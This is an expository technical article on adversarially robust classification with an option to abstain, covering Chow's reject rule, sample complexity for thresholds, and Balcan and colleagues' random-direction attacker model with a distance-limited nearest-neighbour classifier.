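# Choosing Decision Regions and Abstention Rules from Data for Adversarially Robust Classification

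## The problem, the terms and the kinds of data a learner may have

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, healthy or ill, stop sign or speed limit. Machine learning builds such rules from examples, and they often work well on new inputs that resemble those examples, but they can fail badly when somebody alters an input on purpose. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign, which may lead an object detector to report a speed limit sign. The stickers are an adversarial perturbation, a change that an attacker makes to an input to get a wrong prediction while the true label, here "stop sign", stays the same.

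A defender can try to make the classifier correct on altered inputs too. A more modest defence is to let it abstain, which means declining to make a prediction. A diagnostic program that abstains can send the patient for further tests, and a self-driving car can come to a controlled stop or ask a person to take over. The designer must then decide which inputs the classifier should abstain on and what it should predict for the rest. Guarantees that hold regardless of the data are often weak in this setting, and some are impossible, so it matters how well samples can guide these decisions.

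### Decision regions and the attacker

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, one for each label, and an attack succeeds by moving an input across a boundary. In a simple case, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 100, and the classifier labels those below 50 "negative" and the rest "positive". For images, the space has thousands of dimensions and the boundary is a complicated surface, but an attack still works by moving the input across it.

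The attacker's power needs a limit, or nothing could be learned. In *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser (2023) writes $U(x)$ for the perturbation set of an input $x$, the set of all altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce. On the line, $U(x)$ might contain every number within 10 of $x$. For images, $U(x)$ is often the set of all pictures that differ from $x$ by at most a small fixed amount in each pixel. We assume that every member of $U(x)$ has the same label as $x$. If $U(x)$ is so large that it contains inputs from another class, this assumption is false and the definitions below penalise correct answers.

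Robust error is the probability that the attacker can turn an input into one that receives a wrong label. For a classifier $h$ and pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its true label from a distribution $D$,

$$R_U(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z) \neq y \text{ and } h(z) \neq \text{"don't know"}\,\right].$$

Montasser's classifiers mostly can't abstain, so the last condition isn't needed. Laidlaw and Feizi include it, and so does *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020). If the attacker may also leave the input unchanged, ordinary mistakes count towards robust error, so robust error can't be lower than the ordinary error rate.

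A classifier that always abstains has zero robust error but is useless, so a report of robust error must also include the natural abstention rate, which is the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier abstains. Laidlaw and Feizi count these abstentions, along with wrong labels on unaltered inputs, as "natural error". But Balcan and colleagues count abstentions and wrong labels separately, which makes it easier to see what a method loses in exchange for robustness.

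Suppose ten inputs are equally likely. Five are negative, at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 42, and five are positive, at 58, 65, 75, 85 and 95. A boundary at 50 classifies all ten correctly without an attack. An attacker who can move an input by up to 10 can move 42 to 52 and 58 to 48, so two of the ten inputs are vulnerable. The table adds a band of abstention around the boundary and then a stronger attacker.

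| Attacker's reach | Classifier abstains on | Robust error | Natural abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nothing | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 44 to 56 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | nothing | 40% | 0% |
| 20 | 44 to 56 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 37 to 63 | 0% | 20% |

Against the weaker attacker, the classifier abstains on no natural inputs, because the band lies in the empty stretch between the classes. Against the stronger one, it abstains on a fifth of them. The width of the empty stretch, 16 here, explains the difference. A classifier that must always answer needs a boundary that the attacker can't reach from either class, so the stretch has to be wider than twice the attacker's reach. If the classifier can abstain, the attacker must move an input from one class past the whole band, and the band can extend almost to the nearest natural input on each side. The stretch then only has to be wider than the attacker's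 reach.

### Chow's rule: abstention without an attacker

The theory of when to abstain is much older than the study of adversarial perturbations. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked it out in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and misreading a digit cost more than setting the document aside for a clerk. Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its sequel, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

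Let a correct answer have loss 0, a wrong answer loss 1, and an abstention a fixed loss $c$ between 0 and 1. If misreading a cheque costs 50 dollars to put right and a manual check costs 10, then $c = 0.2$. Assume that the designer knows the probability of each class given the input. Answering with the most probable class, whose probability is $m(x)$, has an expected loss of $1 - m(x)$, so the best policy abstains exactly when this exceeds $c$. With two classes, this means abstaining when the probability of "positive" lies between $c$ and $1-c$. At $c = 0.2$, the policy answers whenever the more probable class has a probability above 0.8, and, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. If $c$ is above one half, the best two-class policy never abstains, because answering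 with the more probable class has an expected loss of at most one half.

Chow's own example had two equally common classes with bell-shaped (normal) distributions of equal spread. Put the negatives around 40 and the positives around 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The rule abstains within a distance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1 - \mu_2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{c} - 1\right) = \frac{100}{20}\,\ln 4 \approx 6.9$$

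of the midpoint, which is to say between about 43 and 57. Always answering would give an error rate of 15.9%. With the band, the classifier abstains on 33.4% of inputs and mislabels 4.5%, and the average cost falls from 0.159 to about 0.112. Roughly two thirds of the abstentions fall on inputs that it would have labelled correctly. Chow noted that this waste is typical, and that it gets worse as one pushes the error down: at the margin each further abstention prevents only $c$ errors, so at $c = 0.2$ it takes five to prevent one.

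He also found that the error rate follows from how the abstention rate changes with $c$. An operator can therefore calculate the error rate from counts of rejected inputs, without checking any labels. This is an early example of using unlabelled data to calculate something that seems to need labels, though the calculation is only as good as the class probabilities it relies on.

The rule's weakness is its reliance on those probabilities. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that realistic noise statistics are usually hard to get. An attacker adds to the problem because the probabilities describe natural inputs, not ones an attacker has altered. In the example above, the rule would abstain on a true negative at 45. If an attacker moves that input to 60, the rule gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 and wrongly answers "positive". One fix, which Balcan and colleagues adopt, is to keep the form of Chow's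 objective but replace ordinary error with robust error.

### What samples reveal about a threshold

A learner who doesn't know the distribution has to work from samples. The usual assumption is that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution $D$. In Montasser's basic setting, the training examples are clean in this sense, and the attacker acts only on the inputs that the finished classifier has to label.

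The learner also needs a hypothesis class, which is its reference set of classifiers. Thresholds on a line are about the smallest useful class. Each threshold $t$ gives a classifier that labels points at or above $t$ positive and points below $t$ negative.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis and written $d$, measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label any single point either way, depending on whether $t$ is to its left or right. But no threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative, so $d = 1$. Intervals label the points between two adjustable ends positive. They can label two points in all four ways, but they can't label the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so $d = 2$. In ordinary learning, with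 no attacker, a class is learnable exactly when $d$ is finite.

A class of classifiers is learnable if, for any target error and confidence, a finite number of examples is enough to reach them. That number is the sample complexity. For example, suppose some threshold labels everything correctly, and the learner picks any threshold that fits its $n$ examples. Its error can exceed 5% only if no example fell in the 5% of probability nearest the true threshold on one side. Counting both sides, the probability of this is at most $2 \times 0.95^n$, which drops below 5% at $n = 72$. So 72 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution.

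The realizable case assumes that some classifier in the class makes no error. The agnostic case drops this assumption, and the learner instead tries to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier in the class. Standard bounds for the agnostic case require on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several thresholds.

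Whether a problem is realizable or agnostic depends on the kind of error. The ten inputs above are realizable for ordinary error, since a threshold at 50 fits them all. They are not realizable for robust error against an attacker with a reach of 10, because protecting the negative at 42 requires a threshold above 52, while protecting the positive at 58 requires one of 48 or less. A threshold can protect only one of the two, so the lowest robust error it can achieve is 10%, for instance at 53. An attacker can therefore make a realizable problem agnostic without changing the training data.

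The version space is the set of classifiers in the class that agree with all the labelled examples so far. For the ten inputs, it holds the thresholds above 42 and up to 58. The disagreement region is the set of inputs on which at least two of those classifiers give different labels, which here is everything strictly between 42 and 58. The University of Washington lecture *Binary Classification* illustrates both terms with straight lines that separate points in a plane. In its example, all the lines that agree with the labelled examples give the same label to a new point outside the disagreement region, so the learner can infer that label without requesting it.

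A learner can abstain in the disagreement region, a rule that requires no class probabilities. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses the term "selective classification" for prediction with an option to decline, and studies the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer. For thresholds in the realizable case, a fresh input lands in the disagreement region only if it is the highest negative or the lowest positive among all $n+1$ inputs. Because the inputs are drawn independently from $D$, the fresh one is no more likely than any other to hold either position, so the probability that it lands in the region is at most $2/(n+1)$, or 2% after 99 examples. Coverage therefore improves with more samples. This bound applies only to fresh inputs from $D$, and an attacker can deliberately move an input into the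 region.

### What "worst case" ranges over

A worst-case bound is a guarantee that holds for every member of a set, so it means little unless the reader knows what is in the set.

The worst case may be taken over a set of distributions. The figure of 72 examples is worst case in this sense, because it holds for every distribution that some threshold fits. Montasser calls such guarantees distribution-free. They require no prior knowledge of the data, but they must also cover contrived distributions that may never occur in practice. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) consider a setting without an attacker and minimise abstention subject to a separate limit on the error in each class. They prove that, for the least favourable distribution, the smallest achievable excess over the lowest possible abstention rate with $n$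 samples is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times the data.

Distribution-specific results assume a fixed distribution, or a narrow family of them, and can differ greatly from distribution-free results. Montasser cites 2018 work by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues on data drawn from two spherical normal distributions in $k$ dimensions. Ordinary learning then needs only a constant number of samples, while robust learning needs a number that grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{k}$.

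Robust error is worst case over the perturbations in $U(x)$, because a single harmful one is enough to count against the classifier. Balcan and colleagues soften this with a model in which the directions the attacker can move an input are random, and the attacker then makes the most damaging move those directions allow. Montasser's thesis includes a setting that restricts the attacker less, with no perturbation set and test inputs that may be arbitrary.

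The two choices are independent. Montasser's main definitions are worst case over both and require a single sample size that suffices for every distribution and for the worst perturbation of each input. A theorem may instead hold for every perturbation but only for data whose classes lie far apart, or for every distribution but only against an attacker restricted to random directions. A reader who compares two bounds without checking these assumptions can easily conclude that one method is better when its bound only holds against a weaker attacker.

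### What the learner may see

Settings also differ in the data they grant, and six kinds of access matter for the comparison.

- Labelled training samples are independent, unaltered draws from $D$ with their true labels. In the threshold example they are what narrows the version space to the stretch between 42 and 58.
- Held-out samples are further labelled draws that played no part in building the classifier. Its errors on them give an unbiased estimate of its errors on new data, which makes them suitable for tuning a single setting such as the width of the abstention band.
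- Samples from related tasks come from other problems of the same type. Several hospitals might each have their own threshold for the same blood test, and a band width that served the earlier ones well is a reasonable starting point for the next.
- Unlabelled test inputs are the very inputs that the learner has to classify, available as a batch before it commits to any answer. The attacker may already have altered them. Even so, a dense cluster at 50, where the training sample had nothing, is a warning that no training set could have given.
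- In a stream partly written by the attacker, inputs arrive one at a time. Some are draws from $D$ and some are the attacker's insertions, and the learner has to answer or abstain on each without knowing which kind it is.
- Full knowledge of the distribution replaces samples altogether. It may cover inputs and labels together, as Chow assumed, or only the inputs, in which case the learner knows how common each region of the line is but still has to find out where the threshold lies.

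## An attacker who moves inputs in a random direction

The attackers in the examples so far could move an input only a limited distance. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can move an input any distance in feature space, but only along randomly chosen directions. (This is the retitled final version of their 2020 paper cited above.) A classifier that must always answer does badly against this attacker, however far apart the classes are. A simple rule that can abstain makes almost no errors, provided that the classes are well separated and the feature space has many more dimensions than the attacker controls. The labelled training samples are clean, as in Montasser's basic setting.

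### Small changes that move features a long way

A neural network classifier first maps an input $x$ to a vector $F(x)$ of, say, 512 numbers, called its features, and its final layer then turns that vector into a label. The map $F$ is Lipschitz if, for some constant $L$, the distance between two feature vectors is never more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. When $L$ is small, small changes to the input change the features only slightly. In practice, networks magnify some small changes enormously, and many successful attacks seem to exploit this. Balcan and colleagues treat the magnification as unlimited, which is why their title includes the term "non-Lipschitz".

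In this model, the feature space has $n_2$ dimensions. For each test input $x$, a subspace $S$ of dimension $n_3$ is drawn at random, with every orientation equally likely, and the attacker may add any vector in $S$ to $F(x)$. The attacker can therefore choose any point on a random line through $F(x)$ when $n_3 = 1$, or on a random plane through it when $n_3 = 2$. Before choosing, the attacker knows the network, the classifier, the input, its true label and the subspace. The motivating picture is that the network squashes a small ball of altered inputs into an infinitely thin, infinitely wide pancake at a random tilt in feature space.

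Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced to study algorithms, also combines randomness with an adversary, but there the adversary chooses an input before random noise perturbs it. In the present model, the attacker is stronger because it acts after the random directions are drawn and can make full use of them.

The paper includes a concrete map that behaves this way. Suppose that natural inputs always have whole-number coordinates and that the attacker can move an input by up to a quarter of a unit. The network computes

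$$F(x) = x + \langle w, \mathrm{frac}(x)\rangle\, w,$$

where $\mathrm{frac}(x)$ is the displacement of $x$ from the nearest whole-number point, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and $w$ is a long vector that the network's designer draws at random for each whole-number point. Natural inputs have no displacement, so $F$ leaves them where they are. Now take the input $(1, 2)$ with $w = (300, 400)$, and move it by 0.1 in the direction of $w$, to $(1.06, 2.08)$. The inner product is $300 \times 0.06 + 400 \times 0.08 = 50$, so the features move by $50w$, a distance of 25,000. If the true label depends on whether the first coordinate is at least one half, the attacker's change can't affect it.

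A designer who knew about the whole numbers could defeat this attack by rounding each input. But the authors consider an already-trained network that still lets attackers push features across the decision boundary, perhaps despite training methods meant to make it robust. They advise keeping the network as it is and changing only the final step, so that the classifier abstains on feature vectors too different from the training data.

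### Why a classifier that must answer fails

Theorem 3.1 of the paper, which is proved by comparing volumes, applies to classifiers that label every point of the feature space. For any such classifier with at least two labels, any data distribution and any small number $\eta > 0$, there is at least one class for which the attacker, given a single random direction, succeeds with probability at least $1/2 - \eta$ on all but a fraction $\eta$ of the examples.

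1. Choose a distance $\rho$ such that, in every class, at least $1-\eta$ of the examples have features within $\rho$ of the origin.
2. Draw a huge ball around the origin, of radius $R$. Make $R$ so large that a shift of the ball by $\rho$ leaves at least $1-\eta$ of its volume inside the original ball.
3. The labels divide the ball's volume among them, so at least one label, $y^*$, fills no more than half. A point drawn at random from the ball therefore has some other label with probability at least $1/2$.
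4. Take an example of class $y^*$ that lies within $\rho$ of the origin, and centre the ball on it. The shifted ball nearly coincides with the old one, so a random point in it has a label other than $y^*$ with probability at least $1/2-\eta$.
5. Drawing a random point from a ball centred on the example amounts to drawing a random direction and then a distance. So for at least $1/2-\eta$ of all directions, there is some distance at which the label is wrong. The attacker can choose the distance, and wins.

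The theorem holds no matter how far apart the classes are or how the designer chose the boundary. More samples can't help either, because the theorem applies even to a designer who knows the distribution exactly.

A flat boundary between two classes is vulnerable to this attacker. From a point on either side, half of all directions lead across it, and if the attacker may travel both ways along a line, only lines parallel to the boundary are safe. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a linear classifier failed on every example. The designer could wrap the boundary tightly around the negative examples. A random line from a positive example would then almost always miss the negative region, but every line from a negative example would leave it.

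The proof in fact gives more than the theorem states. Let $p_y$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $y$, and $v_y$ the share of the big ball that has label $y$. Apart from terms that vanish with $\eta$, the attacker succeeds on class $y$ with probability at least $1 - v_y$, so the robust error is at least

$$\sum_y p_y (1 - v_y) \;\geq\; 1 - \max_y p_y.$$

A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most common label has exactly this error. So any classifier that must answer has a robust error of at least 90% with ten equally common classes, and at least 50% with two. If 99% of inputs belong to one class, the lower limit on the average error is only 1%, but the attacker's successes would be on inputs from the rare class, which may be the one the classifier was built to find.

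The random direction is essential to the theorem. Balcan and colleagues contrast it with an attacker who can change any one feature by any amount. If all the positive examples are at $(1,1,1)$ and all the negative ones at $(-1,-1,-1)$, a classifier that predicts the majority sign of the three features is safe from this attacker, because two features still have the right sign after one change. In two dimensions no classifier would be safe, since $(1,-1)$ is one change away from both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and can have only one label. If the attacker instead moves the three-dimensional examples a long enough distance in a random direction, the direction determines all three signs. Half of all directions turn most of a positive example's signs negative, so the majority rule fails, as the theorem predicts.

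Theorem 3.1 was inspired by an earlier result by Adi Shamir and colleagues about attackers who change a few coordinates of the input itself by any amount. Those attackers can choose which wrong label to produce, but the result covers only classifiers that divide the space with a limited number of flat boundaries. Theorem 3.1 covers every division of the space, for an attacker who accepts any wrong label.

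### Nearest neighbours with a distance limit

If the classifier may abstain, it no longer has to put a label on the vast regions where there are no data. The rule that Balcan and colleagues analyse is about as simple as such a rule can be. The learner stores the feature vectors of $m$ labelled training examples. To classify an input, it finds the nearest stored vector. If that vector is closer than a threshold $\tau$, the learner gives its label, and otherwise it answers "don't know". The decision regions are therefore made up of balls of radius $\tau$ around the training examples, and the classifier abstains everywhere else. With an infinite $\tau$ this is the ordinary nearest-neighbour method, which always answers and so falls under the impossibility theorem. (The learner can also choose $\tau$ from data, as the next section explains.)

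A second parameter, $\sigma$, deals with outliers. Before classifying anything, the learner deletes every training example within $\sigma$ of an example with a different label. It deletes both members of a conflicting pair because the rule doesn't identify which one is out of place. In the ten-input example on the line, the closest pair with opposite labels is 42 and 58, which are 16 apart. Setting $\sigma = 10$ would delete nothing, and $\sigma = 20$ would delete both.

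### How often the attacker succeeds

We can see why the rule works by starting with one test input, one random line through it, and one training example of a different class at distance $s$ in feature space. The attacker can obtain that example's label only if the line passes within $\tau$ of it. The example lies on a sphere of radius $s$ around the test input. The lines that pass close enough to the example form a double cone, which cuts two opposite caps from the sphere, each with a rim of radius $\tau$. A cap is flatter than a hemisphere with the same rim, so the two caps together have less area than a whole sphere of radius $\tau$. Surface area in $n_2$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $n_2 - 1$, so the attacker's chance of obtaining this example's label is at most $(\tau/s)^{n_2-1}$.

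Let $r$ be the distance from the test input to the nearest training example of another class. No more than $m$ examples can serve as targets, and each is at least $r$ away. Adding up the chances gives the bound in Theorem 4.1 for a single random direction:

$$\text{robust error} \;\leq\; m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n_2-1}.$$

The theorem assumes that $\tau$ is much smaller than $r$, though for a single line the argument above works for any $\tau$ below $r$. With 50,000 training examples, the bound takes these values:

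| Features ($n_2$) | $\tau/r$ | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 98 (empty) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005% |
| 17 | 0.5 | 76% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 512 | 0.5 | about $7 \times 10^{-150}$ |
| 512 | 0.97 | 0.9% |
| 512 | 0.98 | 1.6 (empty) |

A probability bound above 1 guarantees nothing. At $\tau/r = 0.5$, each additional feature halves the bound, so the method gives no guarantee at ten features but a useful one at 24. At 512 features, the bound is too small to be physically meaningful. It is more informative that the threshold can reach 97% of the distance between the test input and the wrong class's training examples before the bound rises to 1%.

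The attacker may still fail when the bound is empty, because the sum counts each training example separately. Examples that lie close together block nearly the same lines, so the bound counts those lines many times.

For a subspace of dimension $n_3$, Theorem 4.1 gives

$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3} + m\,c_0^{\,n_2-n_3},$$

where $c > 0$ and $c_0$, between 0 and 1, are constants that the paper leaves unspecified. The proof builds the subspace one random direction at a time and, after each, asks how far away the training example still is in the directions that remain. By a standard result on random projections, that distance is rarely much smaller than $r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}$. The second term in the bound covers the rare exceptions.

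The square root gives a good idea of how much freedom the attacker can have. With 512 features and a subspace of 384 dimensions it equals one half. If $\tau/r$ is also one half, the attacker's subspace passes within $\tau$ of any given wrong-class example at distance $r$ about half the time, and the defence is gone. With a subspace of 100 dimensions, the typical distance is still about 90% of $r$, well outside the threshold. When $n_3$ is fixed and $n_2$ is large, the authors also prove a sharper bound, of order

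$$\frac{m\,(\tau/r)^{q}}{q\,B(n_3/2,\; q/2)},$$

where $q = n_2-n_3$ and $B$ is the Beta function, a relative of the binomial coefficients. For a single direction this improves on the simple bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{n_2}$.

#### When outliers spoil the separation

All of these bounds depend on $r$, and a single mislabelled training example can make $r$ tiny for every test input near it. Networks trained for a long time tend to gather each class around a single point in feature space (neural collapse), but noisy data and imperfect networks leave some examples away from their class's point.

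Theorem B.1 covers the rule with deletion. Suppose that, once the learner has removed the conflicting examples, $N$ balls of radius $\tau/2$ cover what remains, with balls of different classes at least $\sigma$ apart. Suppose also that a natural test input lies in a ball of its own class with probability at least $1-\gamma$. To reach any training example in a wrong-class ball, the attacker has to come within $3\tau/2$ of the ball's centre, and that centre is at least $\sigma + \tau/2$ away. The rest of the argument is as before, except that it counts balls instead of training examples. For $\tau$ much smaller than $\sigma$, the robust error is of order

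$$N\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{(\sigma+\tau/2)\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3} + N c_0^{\,n_2-n_3} + \gamma.$$

Summing over balls instead of examples can tighten the bound a lot when there are few features. With ten features, one random direction and $\tau$ equal to a quarter of the separation, summing over 50,000 examples gives a bound of 19%. If 100 balls hold all the data, the same geometric argument gives $100 \times (1/3)^9$, or about 0.5%, plus $\gamma$. No choice of threshold removes the $\gamma$, which accounts for natural inputs that fall outside the balls of their own class.

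### How often the classifier abstains on natural inputs

A rule with a tiny $\tau$ would be very hard to attack but would almost never answer. The robust error bound holds for any data distribution, but the natural abstention rate is low only if natural inputs fall near the training examples.

Balcan and colleagues give one sufficient condition in terms of covering balls. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\tau/2$ cover all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the natural inputs, and that each ball contains at least a share $\beta$ of them. If one training example falls in a ball, every other point of that ball is within $\tau$ of it, so the classifier answers throughout the ball. With $m$ independent samples, the probability that a given ball receives none is at most $(1-\beta)^m \leq e^{-\beta m}$. The probability that any of the $N$ balls stays empty is then at most $N e^{-\beta m}$. Requiring this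 to be no more than $\gamma$, which from here on is the permitted chance of an unlucky training sample, gives Theorem 4.3: if

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N}{\gamma},$$

then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ the natural abstention rate is at most $\alpha$.

For 100 balls that each hold 1% of the inputs, and $\gamma = 0.05$, this is $100 \ln 2000$, or about 760 samples. For 1,000 balls of 0.1% each, it's about 9,900. When the $N$ balls are disjoint and equally likely, order $N \log N$ samples are also necessary, because the last few balls take many samples to hit.

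The theorem bounds only abstentions. A ball that contains a mixture of classes satisfies the condition just as a ball with one class does, and in a mixed ball the classifier will answer and often be wrong, even without an attacker.

Both guarantees are good at once for some data. In one example, the data lie in small balls of radius $\tau/2$ around the points at distance 1 along each axis of the feature space. Each ball belongs to a single class, and because $\tau < 1/3$, points in different balls are more than 1 apart. With ten features and equally likely balls, 53 samples are enough to include a point from all ten with 95% probability, and the robust error is at most $53 \times (1/3)^9$, or 0.3%. So ten features can be enough if the clusters are few and compact. With 512 features, the learner needs about 4,700 samples, and the bound on robust error drops below $10^{-240}$.

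When the data form no obvious clusters, their doubling dimension can take the place of a count of balls. A distribution has doubling dimension $k$ if doubling the radius of a ball centred on any of its points multiplies the probability inside by at most $2^k$. Points spread evenly along a line segment have $k = 1$, even if the segment lies in a space of 512 dimensions. If $\ell$ is the greatest distance between two natural feature vectors, Theorem 4.4 guarantees that

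$$m \geq \left(\frac{2\ell}{\tau}\right)^{k}\left(k\ln\frac{4\ell}{\tau} + \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

samples are enough, with probability at least $1-\gamma$, for every natural input to lie within $\tau$ of a training example. The natural abstention rate is then zero. The proof derives a suitable set of covering balls from the doubling property and applies Theorem 4.3.

The number of samples needed rises steeply with $k$. For a threshold of a quarter of $\ell$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the formula gives about 550 samples when $k = 2$, about 550,000 when $k = 5$, and 33 billion when $k = 10$. It doesn't depend on the number of features. Robust error is low when the feature space has many dimensions, and abstention is low when the data occupy only a few of them, so the method suits data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface or a few clusters in a high-dimensional space.

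### More examples to match, and more targets to hit

Training examples allow the classifier to answer, but an attacker can also obtain an example's label by moving the input close to it. Increasing the number of examples $m$ therefore improves the abstention bounds but worsens the robust error bound. With enough examples, the balls of radius $\tau$ around those from the wrong class could cover a whole sphere around the test input. Every line through the test input would then hit one of these balls, and the attacker would always succeed.

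How soon this happens depends on the dimension. The number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover a sphere of radius $r$ grows exponentially with $n_2$. A large training set might be enough for ten features, but no training set could be enough for 512. If a learner has exponentially many examples, Balcan and colleagues suggest using a random subsample. They add that estimating each class's density across the space would then be better than using the nearest-neighbour rule.

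The conflict is sharpest if $\tau$ stays fixed. With more data the learner can afford a smaller threshold, since natural inputs then have closer neighbours. By the doubling-dimension bound, and leaving logarithms aside, $\tau$ can shrink in proportion to $m^{-1/k}$ without more abstention. The robust error bound for one random direction then changes in proportion to

$$m \cdot \left(m^{-1/k}\right)^{n_2-1} = m^{\,1-(n_2-1)/k},$$

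as long as the gap $r$ between the classes doesn't close. This falls as $m$ grows whenever $k$ is less than $n_2 - 1$. With ten features and data of doubling dimension 3, ten times as many examples allow a threshold less than half as large, and the bound falls by a factor of 100. If the data fill the feature space, with $k$ close to $n_2$, extra samples bring no such improvement.

### What the guarantees depend on

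The robust error bound assumes that every orientation of the attacker's subspace is equally likely. If the orientation instead follows any distribution whose density over subspaces is at most $\kappa$, the bound grows by a factor of order $\kappa$. In high dimensions, the bound can stay small even when $\kappa$ is very large. For example, in 512 dimensions, less than one part in $10^{99}$ of all directions lie within 40 degrees of a given line. If the attacker's line is random but always within 40 degrees of the one that leads to a particular wrong-class example, the bound for 50,000 examples and $\tau/r = 0.5$ is still below $10^{-49}$, because nearly all lines in such a wide cone lie close to its edge.

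Density doesn't help if the directions lie in a smaller space that also contains the targets, which may well be true of trained networks. If a network gathers ten classes around ten points, those points span at most nine dimensions. Training strengthens the network's response to whatever distinguishes the classes, so it seems quite possible that the changes it magnifies most also lie in those nine dimensions. The exponent in the bound would then be 8 instead of 511, and the bound would again be empty for 50,000 examples at $\tau/r = 0.5$. Another reason for doubt is that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, many more than the 512 feature dimensions, so small changes to it could in principle move the features in every direction. The model applies only if the network strongly magnifies just a few of those directions. If an attacker can move the features any distance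 in any direction, no defence works, including abstention.

**Unlimited distance.** The bounds for the abstaining rule also hold against an attacker who can move only a limited distance, since that attacker has fewer options. The impossibility theorem doesn't carry over in the same way, because its proof relies on very long moves. In 512 dimensions, with $\eta = 0.01$, the big ball in the proof needs a radius about 900 times $\rho$, the distance within which nearly all the data lie. The moves are shorter for a flat boundary halfway between two examples that are a distance $r$ apart. A random direction in 512 dimensions is usually nearly parallel to that boundary, so an attacker starting from either example typically has to travel about $17r$ to cross it. An attacker limited to $3r$ would succeed on about 0.015% of random lines.

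Forced classifiers therefore don't fail against every attacker who has to use random directions. They fail when the network magnifies small changes so much that features end up far outside the region of the data. The abstaining rule also has its advantage there, because it declines to answer. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks limit how far features can move, and that the available directions wouldn't form an exact subspace.

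**Separated classes.** Theorem 4.1 applies to each test input with its own value of $r$. An input that lies within $\tau$ of a wrong-class example and has no closer neighbour of its own class gets a wrong label even without an attack. The theorem gives no guarantee for such inputs, and deleting outliers helps only if they are rare. The impossibility theorem does not assume separated classes, so the paper shows that abstention is necessary for all data and sufficient for well-separated data.

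Robust error doesn't count an abstention on an altered input as an error. But this attacker can always move the features away from every training example, so an attacker who only wants to stop the classifier from answering can always do so. The guarantee that altered inputs rarely get a wrong label is valuable where a person can review the rejected cases, but much less valuable for a system that has to keep working during an attack.

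### People who game a scoring system

The model also applies to strategic classification, in which people and firms adjust what a scoring system can observe about them. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a public rating that divides companies into good and bad places to work. If the rating uses the ratio of managers to ordinary staff, a company can set that ratio to almost anything by giving staff new titles, without changing anyone's pay or duties.

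Suppose each company has a few such levers, can pull them as far as it likes, and an unknown linear rule turns the levers into movements in feature space. Earlier work, such as a 2019 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, assumed that the designer knows this rule or can learn it by experiment. The random-subspace model suits a designer who knows nothing about the rule and has to publish the rating before seeing any manipulation. In this setting, the positive results mean that a rating with the option to abstain is secure against most small sets of levers, but the levers in a given industry may not be among them.

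The impossibility theorem matters less here than it does for images. It guarantees that at least one class is vulnerable, but doesn't specify which. Companies all want to be rated "good", so a rater could label a company "good" only if it is close to known good employers, and "bad" otherwise. The vulnerable class would then be the good employers, who have no reason to pass for bad ones. This classifier always answers and is still hard to game, because it answers "bad" where the nearest-neighbour rule would answer "don't know". The drawback is that good employers who resemble none of the known ones are also rated "bad".

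The assumption that true labels stay the same is also weakest in strategic classification. A barely visible change to an image doesn't change what the image shows, but a company may respond to a rating by treating its staff better, which changes its true label as well as its features. Kleinberg and Raghavan distinguish such improvement from gaming. Balcan and colleagues leave improvement out, so their guarantees apply only to features that a company can change without becoming a better or worse place to work.

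## Setting the abstention distance from data

The nearest-neighbour rule answers only when a training example lies within $\tau$ of the input. The bounds in the last section show how to choose $\tau$, but they depend on quantities that a designer rarely knows, such as the distance between the classes and the number of balls that cover the data. Balcan and colleagues therefore choose $\tau$ by measuring how the rule performs on labelled inputs. For a single task, this takes only a short search. Most of their theory concerns a harder case, in which one threshold must work for many related tasks that arrive one after another.

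### An objective for the threshold

Chow's objective adds the error rate to $c$ times the abstention rate. The robust form replaces ordinary error with robust error:

$$\ell(\tau) = R(\tau) + c\,A(\tau).$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the robust error on a labelled test set, averaged over the attacker's random subspaces, and $A(\tau)$ is the natural abstention rate on the same inputs. At $c = 0.5$, a designer would accept up to two more abstentions to prevent one successful attack.

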